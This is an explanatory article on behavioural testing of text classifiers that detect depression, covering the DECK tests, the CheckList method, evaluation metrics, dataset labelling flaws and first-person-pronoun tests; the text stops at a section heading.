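# Behavioural tests for text classifiers that detect depression

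## Depression classifiers and the limits of held-out scores

A text classifier for depression is a program that labels a piece of writing, or a transcript of speech, as either depressed or non-depressed. Researchers build these programs mainly as screening aids, hoping to find people who have not sought help. Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning*, found 123 publications that met their criteria, most of them from 2020 or later. More than three quarters of the studies used these two labels.

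Researchers usually judge a classifier by its held-out score, which measures how often it correctly labels data kept out of training. A behavioural test is narrower. The tester writes or edits a text so that its wording determines how the model should respond, then compares the model's output with that expectation. This requires no access to the model's internals. CheckList, a method and software package published by Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues in 2020, brought the practice over from software engineering. In *DECK*, Novikova and Shkaruta (2022) wrote 23 such tests for depression, which check for a specified label, an unchanged label or a shift in one direction. They wrote the tests because they distrusted held-out scores, and the results from their own models support that distrust.

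### From language model to classifier

Novikova and Shkaruta used BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, which are pretrained language models, neural networks that learned general patterns of English from large amounts of unlabelled text. They are small by present standards. BERT and RoBERTa each have a little over 100 million adjustable weights, and ALBERT has about 12 million.

Fine-tuning turns such a network into a classifier. The software splits each text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and puts a special start token in front. The network converts each token into a list of numbers that depends on the tokens around it, and the start token's list serves as a summary of the whole text. Novikova and Shkaruta added one layer on top, which converts that summary into two raw scores, one per label. They then passed the labelled training texts through the network three times in small batches, adjusting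 the weights after each batch to raise the correct label's score relative to the other. Training took about two hours per model.

A function called softmax turns the two raw scores into two positive numbers that add up to 1. If the raw score is *a* for depressed and *b* for non-depressed, the softmax output for depressed is e^a / (e^a + e^b). Raw scores of 1 and 0 give 0.73, and equal scores give 0.5. The classifier chooses the label with the larger output. Novikova and Shkaruta call this output the prediction confidence, and most of their tests use it in place of the label because it can change even when the label doesn't. Training does not guarantee that an output of 0.73 means a 73% chance that the writer is depressed, and fine-tuned networks often give outputs near 0 or 1 for texts they misclassify.

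### What the scores measure

Take 100 texts, 20 of them by depressed writers. A classifier labels 25 texts depressed and is right about 15 of those.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all texts with the correct label | 85 / 100 = 85% |
| Precision | Share of texts labelled depressed that really are | 15 / 25 = 60% |
| Recall (sensitivity) | Share of depressed texts labelled depressed | 15 / 20 = 75% |
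| Specificity | Share of non-depressed texts labelled non-depressed | 70 / 80 = 87.5% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2PR / (P + R) | 66.7% |

Accuracy and F1 can both be high for a model that has learned nothing. A classifier that never labels a text "depressed" would have 80% accuracy here and a recall of zero. F1 does not count correctly labelled non-depressed texts, so it can be high for a classifier that labels every text "depressed". Such a classifier has perfect recall, and its precision equals the share of depressed texts in the data. Its F1 is 33% in this example but 67% on a set where half the texts are depressed, so an F1 in the sixties may be very weak evidence that a model has learned anything.

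Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, so a classifier that always predicts the same label scores 50%. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random depressed text gets a higher output than a random non-depressed one. It doesn't depend on a cut-off between the labels, and guessing scores 0.5. The evaluation code printed in Novikova and Shkaruta's paper passes final labels to the AUC function instead of softmax outputs, so the figure they report as AUC is balanced accuracy.

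### The PHQ-9

Clinical datasets often take their labels from a questionnaire, and DECK takes its list of symptoms from the same place. On the PHQ-9, the nine-item Patient Health Questionnaire, people report how often nine problems have bothered them over the past two weeks:

1. little interest or pleasure in doing things
2. feeling down, depressed or hopeless
3. trouble sleeping, or sleeping too much
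4. tiredness or little energy
5. poor appetite or overeating
6. feeling bad about oneself, or like a failure
7. trouble concentrating
8. moving or speaking slowly, or being unusually restless
9. thoughts of death or self-harm

Each answer on the PHQ-9 scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), for a total between 0 and 27. *Clinical association between current depressive symptoms and odds ratio product* gives 5, 10, 15 and 20 as the lowest scores for mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe symptoms. The usual screening threshold is 10. *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* cites a meta-analysis of 44,503 participants in which 85% of the people whom a semi-structured interview identified as depressed scored 10 or more, and 85% of the rest scored below 10. A label based on the PHQ-9 therefore only approximates a diagnosis.

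### Three datasets and their labels

**TWSELFDIAG** consists of tweets by people who reported a diagnosis. Shen, Jia and colleagues (2017), in *Depression Detection via Harvesting Social Media*, labelled a Twitter user depressed if one tweet, the anchor tweet, matched the pattern "(I'm/ I was/ I am/ I've been) diagnosed depression". This gave them 1,402 users. Their non-depressed users had never posted a tweet containing the string "depress". Novikova and Shkaruta kept tweets from the month before the anchor tweet and removed companies, bots and text in other languages, which left about 23,500 tweets, split almost evenly between the classes. They classified single tweets and gave each one its author's label, so a remark about a football match counts as depressed if its author later reported a diagnosis. The diagnosis may also be old, and *Deep Temporal Modelling of Clinical Depression through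 Social Media Text* (2022) judged only about 20% of the users it took from this collection to be genuine ongoing cases.

**TWPHMDEPR** reuses tweets that Karisani and Agichtein (2018) collected for a different purpose. In *Did You Really Just Have a Heart Attack?*, they wanted to separate tweets that report a real case of an illness from tweets that merely name it. They searched Twitter for the everyday names of six conditions and sorted 7,192 tweets by hand into reports about the author, reports about someone else, general awareness and uses unrelated to health. Novikova and Shkaruta used 273 depression tweets as their depressed class and 273 tweets about Alzheimer's disease, cancer, heart attack, Parkinson's disease and stroke as their control class.

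**DAIC-WOZ** contains 189 clinical interviews. They were conducted by Ellie, an animated interviewer controlled by a person in another room, according to *DAIC-WOZ Depression Database*, the official documentation from the University of Southern California's Institute for Creative Technologies. Participants are labelled depressed if they score 10 or more on the PHQ-8, which omits the PHQ-9's item on death and self-harm. Novikova and Shkaruta, however, attribute the labels to the PHQ-9. They also split the interviews, which last 16 minutes on average, into about 24,000 utterances, 22% of them from depressed participants. Here too the label applies to the person, so even a "yes" from a depressed participant counts as a depressed text.

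### How the DECK models scored

Novikova and Shkaruta tested their best models first on held-out data from the training source (in-distribution) and then on the other two datasets (out-of-distribution). The table gives F1 in per cent, with an asterisk for in-distribution results. The last row, calculated from the make-up of the test sets, gives the score of a program that always answers "depressed".

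| Trained on | Model | Tested on TWPHMDEPR | Tested on TWSELFDIAG | Tested on DAIC-WOZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TWPHMDEPR | ALBERT | 100.00* | 52.63 | 37.51 |
| TWPHMDEPR | BERT | 96.55* | 18.82 | 36.56 |
| TWPHMDEPR | RoBERTa | 100.00* | 44.54 | 13.07 |
| TWSELFDIAG | ALBERT | 69.05 | 75.04* | 36.61 |
| TWSELFDIAG | BERT | 70.89 | 77.00* | 39.29 |
| TWSELFDIAG | RoBERTa | 70.73 | 79.66* | 37.50 |
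| DAIC-WOZ | RoBERTa | 65.06 | 11.80 | 13.07* |
| none | always "depressed" | about 67 | 69.0 | 45.9 |

RoBERTa's in-distribution F1 is 100% on TWPHMDEPR, 79.66% on TWSELFDIAG and 13.07% on DAIC-WOZ. The perfect score comes from only 57 test tweets, so a true error rate of 5% would still be compatible with it. On DAIC-WOZ, the model's accuracy is 68.42%, lower than the 70.2% that labelling every utterance non-depressed would give. The published figures imply that RoBERTa recognised only about 160 of the 1,994 depressed utterances in the test set, a recall of 8%. BERT and ALBERT do not appear in the DAIC-WOZ row because neither did significantly better than chance there. The task may be as much at fault as the models, since a single utterance contains so little information.

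Scores mostly fall sharply on outside data. RoBERTa trained on TWPHMDEPR drops from 100% to 44.54% on the other Twitter set and to 13.07% on the interviews. A later table in the same paper gives 24.04% for the interviews without explaining the discrepancy, but both figures are very low. Novikova and Shkaruta highlight one smaller drop, of only about nine points, when RoBERTa trained on TWSELFDIAG is tested on TWPHMDEPR. They had compared the datasets by the distance between their sentence embeddings (numerical representations of sentences produced by language models), and these two were the closest pair.

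That success looks small when compared with the last row of the table. Half of the TWPHMDEPR tweets are labelled depressed, so always answering "depressed" scores about 67%, and RoBERTa's 70.73% is not far above that. The similarity between the two Twitter sets did not help in the other direction either. Of the 14 out-of-distribution scores, 11 are below the score for the constant answer. A model with a low F1 may still have learned something, since a model that rarely predicts depression can have good precision but poor recall. However, these scores are not evidence that the models can recognise depression in unfamiliar text.

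The best models may also not be typical, because fine-tuning involves chance. A number called the seed fixes the random choices, such as the starting values of the new layer and the order of the training texts. Novikova and Shkaruta trained each model on TWSELFDIAG with six seeds. BERT's mean accuracy was 0.577, with a standard deviation of 0.137, against 0.755 for the BERT model they went on to test. Its mean F1 of 67.4% is below the 69.0% of the constant answer. ALBERT varied less, with a mean accuracy of 0.688 and a standard deviation of 0.105. RoBERTa, the best performer in the main results, had a mean F1 of 0.512 and a standard deviation of 0.380. That spread would be consistent with two of the six runs labelling almost nothing depressed and the other four doing well. The DECK test results describe only the selected models, and a model from another training run on the same data could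 behave quite differently.

### Why a held-out score can mislead

A shortcut cue is a feature that predicts the label in one dataset but is not a sign of the condition. Suppose researchers collect posts by depressed people through a clinic in Leeds and control posts from a national survey panel. The word "Leeds" then predicts depression. A classifier that relies on it will do well on held-out posts, because they come from the same collection, but will fail on posts from anywhere else.

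TWPHMDEPR seems to have a cue of this kind. Karisani and Agichtein found their tweets by searching for disease names, so a program that looked for the word "depression" could separate DECK's two classes without using any information about how the writer felt. On the original task, where both classes name the same disease, their best model had an average F1 of 0.695. That model was older and simpler than BERT, so the comparison is loose, but much of the gap between 0.695 and 100% is probably due to DECK's task being easier. TWSELFDIAG has a similar flaw because its control users, by definition, had never posted the string "depress". In interview data, the interviewer's questions can reveal the label.

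### Accuracy in current reviews

Most studies report much better results than DECK's interview figures. Fisher and colleagues pooled 43 studies and found an accuracy of 0.80, with precision of 0.78 and recall of 0.76 in the studies that reported them. Balanced accuracy, available for 16 studies, was only 0.71. The two sets of studies differ, but the gap suggests that some of the accuracy comes from the larger, non-depressed class. They also took the best model from each study and left out work based only on social media. More than half of the studies in their wider review used DAIC-WOZ or related data. Arias de la Torre, Dahl and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Performance of Language-based Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*, reviewed ten studies, in which BERT-type text models had an AUC between 0.85 and 0.95 and an F1 between 0.73 and 0.90. They conclude that language-based models perform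 about as well as the PHQ-9. This seems generous, because every study relied at least partly on questionnaire scores for its labels.

Performance also varies widely between models, which an average doesn't show. Zhang, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Text-Based Depression Estimation Using Machine Learning With Standard Labels*, included only models with labels from clinicians or the PHQ-9. Across 15 models, the pooled correlation between prediction and label was 0.605, which is strong, but they estimate that the correlation in a new study could fall between 0.140 and 0.851. One model correctly identified 96% of participants with depression but only 25% of those without it, while another correctly identified 33% and 86%, respectively.

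Few of these results come from tests on data from outside the training source. Arias de la Torre and colleagues give inconsistent counts, but by each count at least six of the ten studies tested only on data from the same source as the training data. The 15 models in the review by Zhang and colleagues were all tested with forms of cross-validation, which rotates the held-out portion within a single dataset. All three reviews finished their searches in 2025, so they do not cover the language models released since.

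Tests on outside data have given conflicting results. *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (2026) rebuilt a text model for CMDC, a Chinese interview corpus, and matched its published performance, with an F1 of about 0.95 and an AUC of about 0.98. On MODMA, another Chinese corpus, the model's macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) was 0.265, while giving everyone the majority label would score at least 0.33. Its AUC was 0.672, so it still ranked people somewhat better than chance, but its threshold for classifying someone as depressed no longer worked. The MODMA test had only 36 participants. Results on a third Chinese corpus were also poor, with macro-F1 between 0.127 and 0.446 depending on the clinical cut-off.

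*DepressLLM* (2025) is the main counter-example. This large language model was adapted to depression with personal narratives and tested on outside data, DAIC-WOZ. It reached an AUC of 0.920 when a questionnaire score of 5 or more counted as depressed. At the usual cut-off of 10, its AUC was 0.880, barely above the 0.875 of its baseline, the general-purpose model GPT-4.1. Larger models given more text may well transfer better than BERT models given single utterances. A good score on outside data also makes it unlikely that a model depends on cues found only in its training source, though it could still depend on cues that the two sources share.

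## The CheckList method and its three kinds of test

CheckList has three kinds of test. A minimum functionality test (MFT) is a set of simple texts with known labels. An invariance test (INV) edits a text in a way that should leave the prediction unchanged. A directional test (DIR) edits a text in a way that should move the prediction in a specified direction, or at least not in the opposite direction.

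### Origins in software testing

In white-box testing, software engineers read a program's code and choose inputs that exercise each part of it. In black-box testing, they ignore the code and work from a description of what the program should do. CMU's *Model Testing beyond Accuracy*, a set of lecture slides, gives the example of a function that returns the next calendar date. The tester tries leap years and months of different lengths because the calendar's rules differ for them. Black-box testing suits language models, whose millions of weights do not divide into parts that a person could read and check. It also works on commercial systems whose makers keep the weights private.

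Most tests need a right answer to compare the output with. Often nobody has one, and working it out would be slow or expensive. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed running the program, changing the input in a way that has a predictable effect on the output, and running it again to check whether the output is as predicted. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network, which is hard to check when the network is large. But if every link runs both ways, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A. If the program returns two different distances, it contains an error, even though the tester doesn't know the true distance.

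Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write a rule of this kind as an implication:

R_i(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_o(f(x₁), f(x₂))

If inputs x₁ and x₂ are related by R_i, then the program's outputs f(x₁) and f(x₂) must be related by R_o. For example, if x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁, then f(x₂) must equal f(x₁). One collection contains 191 such rules for language tasks, taken from 44 papers. None of the papers was published before 2018, so the idea took about twenty years to reach this field.

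### The grid of capabilities and test types

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, modelled the MFT on the unit test, which is a small check of one piece of a program. They modelled the INV and DIR on metamorphic testing. They arranged the tests in a grid, where each column is a type of test and each row is a capability, something a model should be able to handle to do its task well. The tester writes at least one test for every cell that makes sense.

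Ribeiro and colleagues suggest testing ten capabilities: vocabulary, synonyms and antonyms, robustness to typos and irrelevant additions, named entities (people and places), fairness, the order of events, negation, coreference (whom a pronoun refers to), semantic roles (who did what to whom) and logical consistency. They expect testers to add capabilities specific to their task, as Novikova and Shkaruta did with the PHQ-9 symptoms.

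This part of the grid shows failure rates for Google's commercial sentiment service, which judges whether a text is positive, negative or neutral.

| Capability | MFT | INV | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 15.0% | 16.2% | 34.6% |
| Named entities | 0.0% | 20.8% | no test |
| Negation | 76.4% | no test | no test |

The middle row shows the value of using more than one type of test. A tester who had written only MFTs for named entities would have found nothing wrong. The INV replaced one place name with another in tweets to airlines, which should not change the sentiment, but the service failed about a fifth of the cases.

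### How testers make the cases

The quickest way to write many cases is a template, a sentence with slots. Ribeiro and colleagues tested negation with "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}." and a list of words for each slot. Suppose the lists are *didn't* and *can't say I*; *love* and *like*; and *food*, *flight* and *service*. The software combines every entry with every other, which gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 cases:

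| | food | flight | service |
|---|---|---|---|
| didn't love | I didn't love the food. | I didn't love the flight. | I didn't love the service. |
| didn't like | I didn't like the food. | I didn't like the flight. | I didn't like the service. |
| can't say I love | I can't say I love the food. | I can't say I love the flight. | I can't say I love the service. |
| can't say I like | I can't say I like the food. | I can't say I like the flight. | I can't say I like the service. |

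The tester labels the whole template once, here as negative. A classifier that handles "didn't" correctly but labels both "can't say I love" and "can't say I like" as positive would fail six of the twelve cases, a failure rate of 50%. It would pass if the tester tried only "I didn't love the food".

Ten entries in each of the template's three slots would give 1,000 cases. They all have the same sentence structure, so a model that misclassifies one will probably misclassify most of the others, and together they provide less evidence than 1,000 independent cases would.

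CheckList helps testers fill the slots in two ways. It comes with word lists, including first names, countries, nationalities and religions, and it can get suggestions from a masked language model, which is trained to guess hidden words. For "I really ___ the flight", RoBERTa suggested *enjoyed*, *liked*, *loved* and *regret*, which the tester then sorts into positive and negative lists. Sorting is necessary because some suggestions reverse the meaning of a sentence. In the software's documentation, *CheckList*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues show the model's suggested replacements for "good" in "This is a good movie". The first five are *great*, *horror*, *bad*, *terrible* and *cult*. In a test that expects sentiment to stay the same, *bad* and *terrible* would wrongly turn praise into criticism.

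For INVs and DIRs, the tester can instead edit existing texts with a short piece of code. CheckList includes functions that introduce typos, swap names or places, expand contractions and insert "not", and testers can write their own. One in the documentation replaces "John" with "Luke" and "Mark". Given "John is a man", "Mary is a woman" and "John is an apostle", it produces edited versions of the first and third, and the software drops the second. An edit's failure rate therefore covers only the texts it applies to, which may be a small and unusual part of a dataset.

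Ribeiro and colleagues recommend both editing existing texts, which keeps the untidiness of real writing, and writing new ones, which lets the tester cover cases that the dataset rarely contains.

### Formal definitions

Let *f(x)* be the label that a classifier gives to text *x*, and let *p(x)* be its score for one chosen label, such as the softmax output for "depressed". Let *t* be an edit and *t(x)* the edited text. The margins of 0.1 below come from CheckList's sentiment tests.

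| Type | What the tester supplies | When a case fails |
|---|---|---|
| MFT | a text *x* and its correct label *y* | *f(x)* ≠ *y* |
| INV | a text *x* and an edit *t* that should not matter | *f(t(x))* ≠ *f(x)*, and *p* changes by more than 0.1 |
| DIR (score should not fall) | a text *x* and an edit *t* | *p(t(x))* < *p(x)* − 0.1 |
| DIR (score should not rise) | a text *x* and an edit *t* | *p(t(x))* > *p(x)* + 0.1 |

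In its plain form, an INV requires only that *f(t(x))* = *f(x)*. The margin allows trivial changes close to the boundary between labels. For example, if a classifier chooses "depressed" when *p* is above 0.5 and an edit moves *p* from 0.52 to 0.47, the label changes but the case passes because the score moved by only 0.05. A move from 0.55 to 0.40 fails, but a much larger move from 0.95 to 0.60 passes because the label stays the same. A classifier can therefore have a low failure rate under this rule even if irrelevant edits shift its scores a good deal.

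The DIR rule has a margin for the same reason, and it also passes a case when the score does not change. This is sensible for scores near the limit, since a text with a score of 0.99 has almost no room to rise. But some cases cannot fail. If *p(x)* is 0.08, the score cannot drop by more than the 0.1 margin, so the case passes a "should not fall" test whatever the edit does. Such passes may be common, because fine-tuned classifiers often produce scores near 0 or 1.

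Some directional expectation tests (DIRs) specify a label instead of a direction. To test a model that decides whether two questions are duplicates, Ribeiro and colleagues took a pair of questions about England's population and changed "England" to "Turkey" in one of them. The model must label the edited pair "not duplicate", whatever label the original pair had.

Only the MFT needs labelled texts. INVs and most DIRs compare two outputs of the same model, so they can use any text, and Ribeiro and colleagues used unlabelled tweets to airlines. This greatly reduces annotation, but the tester learns less from each case. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4 a pair of sentences and asked it whether the second followed from the first. It answered "neutral", and then "entailment" when they paraphrased the pair. The two answers cannot both be right, but the tester cannot tell from the test alone that the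 first was correct and the second wrong. The model would also have passed the INV if it had given the same wrong answer twice.

### Why INVs and DIRs need MFTs beside them

A classifier that gives every text the same label *c* and the same score *k* cannot detect depression, yet it passes every INV test and every DIR test with a tolerance of 0.1. No edit *t* changes its label, since *f(t(x))* = *c* = *f(x)*, and the change in its score is always *k* − *k* = 0, which is within the tolerance.

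The same is true of any classifier that always gives the same label and whose scores all fall within a range of 0.1. For example, a depression classifier with scores between 0.05 and 0.15 would pass, even though it would never label a text depressed. A DIR test that specified a label, or required the score to move by some minimum amount, could detect such a model. Otherwise the tester needs MFTs with cases of both labels, because a classifier that always outputs *c* passes every case labelled *c*.

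A classifier can do well on a single test by giving nearly every text the same label. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) contains 29 tests for hate speech detectors, 18 made up of hateful texts and 11 of non-hateful ones. All of them are minimum functionality tests (MFTs) in CheckList's terms. SiftNinja, a commercial moderation tool, labelled nearly everything non-hateful, so it was right about 86.6% of the non-hateful cases but only 9.0% of the hateful ones. It scored 100% on five of the non-hateful tests, including one made up of neutral statements that mention a protected group. Google Jigsaw's Perspective scored only 84.1% on that test but recognised 89.5% of the hateful cases, so anyone comparing the two on that test alone would have picked the worse tool.

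Depression classifiers can have the same problem. The RoBERTa model that Novikova and Shkaruta trained on interviews correctly classified about 8% of depressed utterances, so a high pass rate on tests that edit the text would be poor evidence that the model works.

### What the tests found in 2020

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the paid sentiment services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon in November 2019. They also tested BERT and RoBERTa models that they had fine-tuned on SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews. The table gives some of the failure rates in per cent.

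| Test | Type | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly positive or negative adjectives | MFT | 4.0 | 15.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Negated negative ("The food is not poor.") | MFT | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| Negation at the end | MFT | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Negated neutral ("This aircraft is not private.") | MFT | 40.4 | 39.6 | 74.2 | 98.4 | 95.4 |
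| Different place name | INV | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Random web address or user name added | INV | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 11.4 | 7.4 |
| Negative phrase added | DIR | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |

The most striking failures came from sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." A model passed if it answered positive or neutral. The three commercial services failed 90% to 100% of these cases, while RoBERTa failed 7.2%. Even then, not all language models had this weakness, and these figures do not measure the services sold today.

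BERT's result is the most useful one for judging held-out scores. It failed 84.8% of the MFT cases with a negation at the end, but correctly classified 91.5% of the SST-2 validation sentences that contained a negation. Unlike the MFT cases, many of the SST-2 sentences presumably have other words that indicate the sentiment, so a model can classify them correctly without handling the negation.

Some high failure rates in the table reflect something other than the capability in their row. BERT and RoBERTa failed nearly all the negated neutral sentences, but they were trained on SST-2, which has only positive and negative labels. Ribeiro and colleagues counted a score between one third and two thirds as "neutral", which the models had not been trained to produce. The two models also failed most of the neutral sentences that contained no negation (94.6% and 81.8%), so the missing label is probably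 the main cause.

The pattern was similar on harder tasks. A larger BERT model had an F1 of 93.2% on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, but it failed every case of a test with items such as "Aaron is an editor. Mark is an actor. Who is not an actor?"

### The user study

Ribeiro and colleagues also ran an experiment to test whether the method helps people find faults. They recruited 18 people with at least intermediate experience of language processing and gave each two hours to test a BERT model that detects duplicate questions. One group of six had no guidance, the second had descriptions of the capabilities, and the third had the descriptions, templates and word suggestions. The figures are averages per person.

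| | No guidance | Capabilities | Capabilities and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities covered | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Serious bugs found | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

People with the full set of tools found almost three times as many serious bugs as people without guidance. Most of the gain seems to have come from the list of capabilities, which accounts for 3.3 of the 4 extra bugs. The templates multiplied the number of cases by about 40 but added less than one bug. With six people in each group, the difference between the last two columns could easily be due to chance.

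Participants rated the severity of their own bugs, and a bug counted as "serious" if it scored at least 3 out of 5, meaning it was worth investigating and fixing. Self-rating could have inflated the numbers, but a new rater who had written none of the tests gave nearly identical totals. The study covered only minimum functionality tests (MFTs), because Ribeiro and colleagues thought two hours was too short for the other types.

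The team behind Microsoft's sentiment service tried all three types of test in a five-hour session with CheckList's developers. The team came up with about 30 tests and implemented about 20 of them with help. It found many bugs it had not known about, although it already had its own benchmarks for negation. The session had no comparison group, but it suggests that the method can be useful even for a mature product.

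### What a pass or a failure shows

Chen and colleagues use a simple example to show that one correct answer is weak evidence that a program works. A program searches the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 by looking at the middle item and then moving to the upper or lower half. A bug makes it skip an item whenever it moves to the upper half. It finds 25 in the right place but reports that 18 and 40, the items on either side, are not in the list.

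Language models are harder to judge than this program because nobody can see directly which inputs they treat alike. Röttger and colleagues describe their tests as having "negative predictive power": good performance shows that one particular weakness is absent, but not necessarily that the model has a general strength. In CheckList's fairness tests, for example, all three commercial services correctly gave a neutral label to sentences like "I am a black woman." Ribeiro and colleagues conclude only that the services are not unfair enough to fail such simple tests.

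A model can also pass a test for the wrong reason. BERT passed every case in which the testers added a negative phrase such as "You are lame." A program that only counted negative words would also have passed, but it would have failed on cases like "awful, but it wasn't", as BERT mostly did. The second test is needed to tell whether a model takes the whole sentence into account or only counts negative words.

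A pass rate also does not estimate a model's accuracy in use. If a model classifies 300 randomly chosen texts without an error, its true error rate on texts of that kind is unlikely to exceed about 1%. Passing template cases does not support a similar conclusion, because they are not a random sample of anything people write.

Failures are stronger evidence, since one valid counterexample shows that a model does not always behave as required. But a failed test is not always a valid counterexample. Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three large language models, which failed 18% of them on average. When they examined 937 failures by hand, only about 60% were real faults of the model. Most of the rest came from limitations of the method, such as the difficulty of automatically editing a text without changing the correct answer. Testers should therefore read a good number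 of failed cases before quoting a failure rate.

Even when a failure is real, the test doesn't show what caused it. Röttger and colleagues tested two BERT models with the same architecture but different training data. One correctly classified 20.6% of neutral statements mentioning a protected group, and the other 58.7%. The training data must explain much of this difference, but testing only one of the models could not have shown that.

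### Later versions of the method

Researchers have since used language models to write more of the tests. *SANE* (2026), which applies metamorphic tests to language models that grade other models' answers, describes CheckList's grid as fixed and written by people. It notes that AdaTest, a later tool, used language models to propose tests, though people still guided the choice of topics.

In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) object that CheckList leaves developers to design their own tests and that templates produce sentences with too little variety. FLUKE uses GPT-4o to edit existing test data in 17 ways, from misspellings and changes of word order to negation, casual style and Singlish, an English-based creole of Singapore. For classification tasks, paid annotators then check that each edit is correct and fluent, and label the edited text without seeing the original label.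 This produces around 100 edited texts for each kind of edit in each task.

The second check is essential because negating a sentence from a film review changed its sentiment in only 53% of cases. This is partly because FLUKE includes weaker forms of negation, such as "seldom", and double negatives, such as "not unafraid". A tester who assumed that negation always reverses the label would have marked many correct answers as failures.

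FLUKE's main measure, which Otmakhova and colleagues call unrobustness, is the share of pairs in which the model is right about one version and wrong about the other. They count improvements as well as losses, on the grounds that a model whose answer becomes correct after a small edit was relying on the wording. A model that is wrong both times counts as robust, so the measure does not replace accuracy. But when edits change the correct label, the measure does reveal a classifier that always gives the same answer. Such a classifier would score 0% on misspellings that don't change the sentiment and about 53% on negation.

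On sentiment, BERT's unrobustness was 4.0% for misspellings and 22.9% for negation. GPT-5, a much larger model that newer ones have since replaced, had 0% and 16.7%. With so few sentences, the difference between the two models on negation could be due to chance. A comparison of three sizes of Llama 3.1 on school mathematics problems found a similar pattern. Going from 8 billion to 405 billion weights cut unrobustness to misspellings from 10% to 2%, but unrobustness to negation fell only from 22% to 18%.

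## Minimum functionality tests: first-person pronouns as a sign of depression

Four of DECK's 23 tests, T3 to T6, are minimum functionality tests, and all four edit pronouns. They draw on a finding from psychology that depressed people use "I", "me" and "my" more often than other people do, which researchers usually attribute to self-focused attention. The edits barely changed how many texts the classifiers labelled correctly, so the published figures do not support Novikova and Shkaruta's conclusion that their classifiers rely on this marker. The marker is also weak, and researchers have not found it at all in some groups of people.

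### What the four tests require

| Test | Texts edited | Words replaced | Label needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| T3 | non-depressed | I/me/my/mine/myself → they/them/their/theirs/themselves | non-depressed |
| T4 | non-depressed | the same words → he/him/his/himself | non-depressed |
| T5 | non-depressed | the same words → she/her/hers/herself | non-depressed |
| T6 | depressed | they/he/she → I, them/him/her → me, their/his/her → my, and so on | depressed |

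Novikova and Shkaruta reasoned that non-depressed texts already contain first-person pronouns at a normal rate. T3, T4 and T5 lower that rate, so a model that has learned to treat these pronouns as a sign of depression should be even less likely to label the texts "depressed". T6 raises the rate in texts by depressed people, which the model should label "depressed" even without the change.

Suppose a non-depressed user tweets "I left my keys at the gym". T3 changes this to "They left their keys at the gym", and the model passes if it predicts "non-depressed". Many edits produce bad English because the published rules change only the pronouns, so "I am late" becomes "they am late". T6 also has two replacements for "her", and a simple word swap can't choose the right one each time, since "call her" should become "call me" but "call her sister" should become "call my sister".

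CheckList's own MFTs are mostly short sentences whose wording determines the label. T3 to T6 instead reuse texts from the datasets, and in TWSELFDIAG and DAIC-WOZ the labels describe the person rather than the text. A classifier that mislabels the original tweet will probably mislabel the edited one too, so the pass rate reflects both the model's existing errors and any effect of the new pronouns. Novikova and Shkaruta include one CheckList-style sentence, "I talk about myself and my problems a lot", with the expected label "depressed", but only as an example and not as one of the 23 tests. It would make a poor test, since plenty of people talk about themselves a lot without being depressed.

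### The pass rates and the 72% correlation

The table sets the pass rates beside each model's ordinary accuracy on unedited held-out data. All figures are in per cent.

| Trained on | Model | Accuracy | T3 | T4 | T5 | T6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TWPHMDEPR | ALBERT | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| TWPHMDEPR | BERT | 96.49 | 96.30 | 96.30 | 96.43 | 96.55 |
| TWPHMDEPR | RoBERTa | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
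| TWSELFDIAG | ALBERT | 71.45 | 60.19 | 61.38 | 62.06 | 81.58 |
| TWSELFDIAG | BERT | 75.47 | 74.42 | 75.45 | 75.62 | 75.83 |
| TWSELFDIAG | RoBERTa | 76.90 | 69.14 | 69.74 | 70.16 | 86.03 |
| DAIC-WOZ | RoBERTa | 68.42 | 91.21 | 92.91 | 91.97 | 91.96 or 100.00 |

Novikova and Shkaruta report a correlation of 72.3% between the MFT pass rates and ordinary accuracy. They infer from this that the models use the frequency of first-person pronouns to predict depression.

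The inference doesn't follow. Suppose 40 of 100 non-depressed tweets contain a first-person pronoun. One classifier answers "depressed" whenever it finds such a pronoun, so it is right about 60 tweets. Another ignores pronouns and is also right about 60. The T3 edit removes all first-person pronouns, so the first classifier now passes all 100 cases, while the second still passes 60. The pass rate differs from accuracy only for the classifier that depends on pronouns. If anything, a close match between pass rates and accuracy is a reason to suspect that the edits had no effect.

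The match is closer than 72%. The correlation between a model's average pass rate on the four tests and its accuracy is 0.73 or 0.76, depending on which T6 figure one uses for the interview model. Across the six Twitter models alone, it is above 0.99. Both Twitter datasets have classes of roughly equal size, so a test that merely repeated the ordinary evaluation on each class would produce almost exactly this result.

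### The same tweets before and after the edits

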